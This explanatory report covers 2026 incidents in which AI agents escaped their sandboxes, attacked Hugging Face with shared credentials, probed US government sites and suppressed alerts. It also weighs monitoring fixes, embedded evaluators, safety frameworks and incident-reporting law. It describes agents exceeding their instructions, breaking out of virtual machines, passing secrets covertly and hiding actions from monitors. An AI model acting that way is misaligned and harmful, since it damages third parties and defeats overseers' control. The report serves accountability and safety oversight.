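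Even an accurate hundredfold drop could mean less than it seems to, because when agents share what they find, harm isn't proportional to the number that misbehave. Such a drop would have cut the July attack from 700 participants to about seven. But METR traced both the working login keys and the initial way into Hugging Face to one agent, which posted its discoveries for the others. If that agent were among the seven, they might still have got in, though more slowly. It's also possible that so few agents would never have built a useful message board.

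The result also applies mainly to customers. The incident happened in an evaluation that deliberately left out the product safeguards, and OpenAI still needs such tests to learn what its models can do. It could instruct the models to stay within bounds, but if that made them more cautious in general, the test would underestimate their abilities. For evaluations, OpenAI therefore has to rely mostly on its sandboxes, network limits and monitors.

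All of this evidence was retrospective, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. METR and Redwood Research didn't assess the remedies. In August, nobody could yet know how the new measures would perform on a model and a flaw that OpenAI hadn't studied.

### The September escape and the second pause

OpenAI paused part of its training in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and try to break into them, and by 26 August it was slowly resuming some of the work.

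On 20 September, a model in training escaped again. It contacted an outside chatbot through a narrow route to the internet that a configuration error had left open. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need to pause again.

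The September escape involved a different model and a different flaw from July's. But it was the same problem if a developer defines problems by situation and behaviour, because both times a model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to get it. OpenAI had warned in its August report that a model might find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise sound environment. The part of the plan meant to close every route out had therefore failed or wasn't yet complete.

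The monitoring worked better this time. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says a monitor watching the training run detected the contact with the chatbot. The known harm was also far smaller than in July. This is some evidence that the August measures made escapes less severe. It can't show whether escapes became rarer, because OpenAI hasn't published how many runs took place between the two incidents.

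OpenAI also decided that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the new model had done worse in safety tests. In this case a pre-release assessment changed what the company did, which did not happen with the restart of 7 July.

Training resumed on 1 October without an internet connection. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes an offline imitation of the web, with its own search index, copies of pages and a message board where agents can work together. This is a stronger measure than blocking one route at a time, and it leaves agents an approved place to communicate. The drawback is that agents no longer train on the real web, which helps make them more capable.

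An offline sandbox can still fail to contain agents. In one OpenAI experiment, researchers asked agents to break out of the virtual machines separating them from the host computer, and the agents succeeded. In another, agents exchanged test secrets without a network connection or shared files, and OpenAI updated its monitoring to detect that method. Because these were deliberate tests, OpenAI found both weaknesses without an incident.

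By November, OpenAI also had a central system, called Control Room, for stopping research jobs. Every job needs its permission before a model can produce output, and all requests are blocked if Control Room fails. The Insider reports that Control Room halts a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. Most of any future delay would therefore come from people deciding what to do, although a monitor can now order a stop itself.

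OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't seem to think current monitoring is enough. In an essay on 22 November, he proposed that developers agree on a common limit to their models' capability until they can supervise them better. Exame reports that developers might have to meet certain conditions before passing the limit, such as showing they have an alternative to monitors that read a model's reasoning. No company has agreed to be bound by the proposal.

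Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company put off the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security. That condition depends on the company's own judgement, and outsiders have no figure to check the decision to restart against.

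## Who checks the developer's account and what the law requires

Like many other AI developers, Anthropic judges its own progress. The company that runs a model also holds the logs, decides what counts as an incident and chooses when to publish. Its account of a successful fix can therefore mislead readers even if every statement in it is honest.

Suppose customers of the office assistant lost 30 folders in the two months before a fix and 20 in the two months after it, a drop of a third. The team decides that five of the later losses were the customers' own mistakes. The team may be right, but it doesn't apply the same standard to the 30 earlier reports before announcing that losses have halved. Nobody outside the company can correct the figure without reading all 50 reports. The team could also have made the fix look better by waiting for a quieter two months before publishing.

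Outsiders also can't easily check a claim that a search found nothing. Anthropic's first review of its test records, in July 2026, missed a set of sessions that the company itself found the following month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If Anthropic hadn't looked again, the fourth break-in would probably have stayed unknown.

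Even a state government can have trouble getting information from a developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions about them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour and has shared information with his office. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

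Most companies named in public incident records publish no account. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. The database's editors had tagged 48 of them as having an official response, meaning a public acknowledgement from the system's developer or user. Since the editors began tagging responses in 2023, only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one. A response only has to acknowledge the incident, so probably fewer companies explained how they would prevent a repeat, and fewer still later showed that the measure had worked.

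The database relies on news reports, and its editors may have missed some responses. Many deepfake cases also have no known developer to respond. But Richards and colleagues found that knowing who was responsible didn't lead to more accountability, since many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. They also found tentative signs that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. If that pattern holds, Hugging Face could expect a more substantial response than an office worker who lost her contracts. The data predates the incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, so the response rate for those two companies has probably risen.

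### Investigators who work on the company's terms

Outside investigators can correct a company's account only with what the company lets them see. OpenAI set the terms for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The company limited the scope to 7 to 13 July and allowed the three researchers into its offices for only a few days.

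That week began with the restart of OpenAI's tests, so the investigators could document how the repair of 5 and 6 July failed. They couldn't document the warning signs in May and June or the measures OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. Readers therefore depend on OpenAI to explain why staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June.

METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, who worked on site under escort, using an OpenAI computer that stayed there. The researchers found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production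 safeguards, but the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the review, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. METR had better terms for an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* begins with a statement that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A company gives up very little by allowing such a statement, which helps readers judge whether the missing parts matter.

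METR's review of Anthropic's break-ins has broader terms than its work on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research. It is separate from the incident review, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out, so it doesn't test the company's explanation of why its models behaved recklessly.

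In July, METR proposed making such investigations routine. Companies would log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigations would mainly cover the extent of the misbehaviour and its cause, and investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse training data. With that access, they could also rerun the incident with and without the fix. But neither area includes a later check of the fix, so a company would have to agree to one separately.

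### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more permanent arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a strong argument for this. It points out that outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before release, which couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as how it responds to an alert, and nobody can test those by sending questions to a model.

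Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, with access broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design.

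Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is open to question because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators opposed such commercial ties between embedded evaluators and the labs they examine. Accenture may still do good work, but a favourable report from METR would be more persuasive.

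OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors working under narrower terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing its internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.

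UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's work. The team can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to employees whom OpenAI authorises, although it can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

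The agreement partly makes up for these restrictions by allowing Apollo to explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions and to say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's readers will at least know the limits of its evidence, unlike readers of the summer's monitoring review.

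In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The published terms support him, since assessors need the company's permission to talk to each employee, which a member of a safety team wouldn't normally need. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may widen.

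Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints CNBC's reporting, says that OpenAI fired three employees, stating that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An investigator who can't interview people freely will rely more on the records the company chooses to provide.

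None of these arrangements yet commits anyone to retest a fix after an incident. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method that would suit such retests, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. For example, an evaluator could spend a month trying to disprove the claim that an agent in training cannot reach the internet. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitors, in which METR could test the flaws from the summer again.

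### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

An evaluator needs a standard to check a fix against, and the obvious place to look is the developer's own safety framework, the policy describing how it will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, rated 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

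Under the raters' ideal, a company would keep checking whether a safeguard works after installing it, because attackers and tools change even when the model doesn't. It would also decide in advance what level of risk requires action and what level of protection that action must achieve. For the office assistant, the company might decide that if the model proposes deletions outside its folder in more than 1 percent of clean-up requests, its safeguards must block at least 99.9 percent of those deletions. An evaluator could then tell whether a fix met that standard.

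Companies generally scored low on risk treatment, the part of the rating that includes checks on safeguards, with a median of 21 percent. That score also covers which safeguards companies promise, so it doesn't measure follow-up alone. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is more telling because a company that hasn't said what level is acceptable can call almost any improvement a success.

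Independent checks inside the companies were also rare. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a justification. The rating covers what companies had written down, so a developer with a vague policy may still test its safeguards carefully, but outsiders couldn't hold it to that. The rating also predates the incidents and promises of 2026. The raters calculated that a company adopting the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, which suggests that companies could close much of the gap without solving open research problems.

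### What the law requires after an incident

Laws can require a company to report an incident, and some also require it to explain the cause and what it has done in response. None of the four sets of rules in the table explicitly requires the company to show that a fix worked.

| Rules | Who must report | First report due | What the company must say about its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The root cause and corrective measures, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
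| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | At most 15 days, sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing specific; the report gives the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies |
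| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of large frontier models, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

The European Code comes closest to the four-step loop. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The regular updates require a developer to return to an incident after its first announcement, and other parts of the Code commit it to monitoring its models after release. The European Commission's AI Office could use these duties to ask for evidence that a measure worked. But the deadline for the final report depends on when the incident is resolved. The company behind the office assistant might consider the incident resolved on the day it rebuilt the delete tool, and file its final report before it had handled enough clean-up requests to show whether the new tool worked.

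Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A company can still contain the incident, but it should save the old version and tell the authority before retraining the model. Without the old version, nobody can later compare the system with and without the fix.

When developers report an incident in California, SB 53 only requires them to describe it, but two other parts of the law can apply to fixes. A developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it, so a promise to test safeguards becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that it is still legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements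 about catastrophic risk. A company could break that rule by claiming a fix worked when it knew otherwise, but a company that had never checked would be harder to catch.

New York shortens the deadline to 72 hours, which is useful for warning others but too early for any evidence that a fix worked. Illinois takes a different approach with its audit law, SB 315. Auditors typically check whether a company followed its stated procedures, so if those procedures don't include testing a fix after release, a company could pass an audit even though its fix had failed. An audit requirement would therefore close the gap only if auditors also had to examine whether fixes worked.

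California's suit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous. A court order could go further than any of the reporting rules, for example by making OpenAI show that its test environments are secure before it uses them for dangerous evaluations. The case could easily take years, and OpenAI will replace its models and safeguards several times in that period.

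### Ten incidents and the rules for reporting them

These duties apply only if an incident meets the legal definition. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how well such definitions work. They developed eight criteria from existing AI laws and from rules in public health, finance and aviation, then used them to decide whether to escalate each of ten documented cases for international coordination, send an alert, or discard it.

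Five cases led to escalation and two to an alert. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a military targeting system and a company's failure to pass on a credible warning met the criteria for neither. The criteria worked well for incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. At the peak of one episode, Grok users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, yet a single image would rate as only moderately severe. This case still qualified because the criteria allow assessors to combine incidents that share a cause.

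Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the laws and found that the laws would miss more incidents. SB 53 has no provision for combining related incidents, and it sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Most of SB 53's triggers, and nearly all of the EU AI Act's, require harm to have already happened. The main exception is SB 53's rule on deceptive models.

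The 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if the deception rule applied. An incident in which thirty customers lost contracts would almost certainly not qualify. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". Reporting is voluntary for most of them, but not all.

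The test is limited because Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases themselves and worked through them on paper. Their criteria were also meant to identify cases that need an international response, so a national regulator might reasonably want to hear about a case they discarded. Their reading of what the laws leave out depends less on the choice of cases, because it is based on the laws' wording.

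They also propose a remedy for harms that never stop, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of their many users. Regulators can't investigate every such conversation, and a rule that counted each one would be permanently triggered. Banks handle fraud by expecting some losses, setting a tolerance and escalating when losses exceed it. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to act when the rate of a harm rose abnormally. The tolerance would also be the target for the fix, and regulators could check later figures to see whether the rate had come back down. Companies would first have to agree on how to define the harm, and at present they measure different things.

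### How much a company should disclose

The strongest argument for disclosure is that other people can learn from it. Commercial aviation became much safer over decades, and Richards and colleagues credit much of that improvement to shared records of thorough investigations. AI developers face similar problems at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July. A developer that publishes how its agents got out of a sandbox may help a competitor find the same weakness before it leads to an attack on a third party.

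Disclosure also makes companies answerable to people they have harmed, who can't otherwise know whether the cause of the harm is gone. It lets outsiders find mistakes, too. METR's account of the agents' motives differed from OpenAI's first one, and Transluce, without help from the company that ran the agents, found traces of them probing public websites. If a developer publishes only its conclusion that a fix worked, outsiders can't check that conclusion for mistakes.

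Companies have good reasons to be cautious about what they publish, most plainly legal exposure. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified. A lawyer at a quieter company might conclude that publishing less is safer. US courts offer some protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and a similar rule in California, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence. But this protection often doesn't cover the internal analysis that led to the repair, which is what other developers most need.

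Staying silent about an incident also carries legal risks. In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and OpenAI drew more criticism over the hijacked German wiki because Reuters, not the company, revealed it. Companies therefore have some incentive to disclose incidents, which depends on how likely they think it is that somebody else will find out.

Security is a better reason to withhold some details than to withhold results. Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A description of a gap in a monitor could help an attacker and could also reach future models through their training data or the web, as the ExploitGym paper reached OpenAI's agents. But this concern applies to methods, so a developer can still report results. For example, it can say that an agent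 left its sandbox in 3 of 4,000 runs before a repair and in none of 12,000 after it, without explaining how the agent got out.

Reporting takes time from the engineers who are trying to fix the problem and from regulators, who may not have the staff to read what they receive. A company that had to explain every blocked deletion to four governments in four formats would have less time to fix the delete tool. High reporting thresholds such as California's reduce this work but exclude most of the incidents people could learn from. A quarterly table of incident counts, with the number of runs and any change in definitions, would add little work for a company that already tracks its problems properly.

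International aviation rules require investigations of serious near misses, and the investigators look for causes instead of assigning blame, which makes people more willing to report. An AI developer could report its near misses in full to an independent investigator on similar terms and publish only how often they happen. This would be harder to justify if an AI agent had entered someone else's systems, because the victim has a claim to know what happened and perhaps to be compensated.
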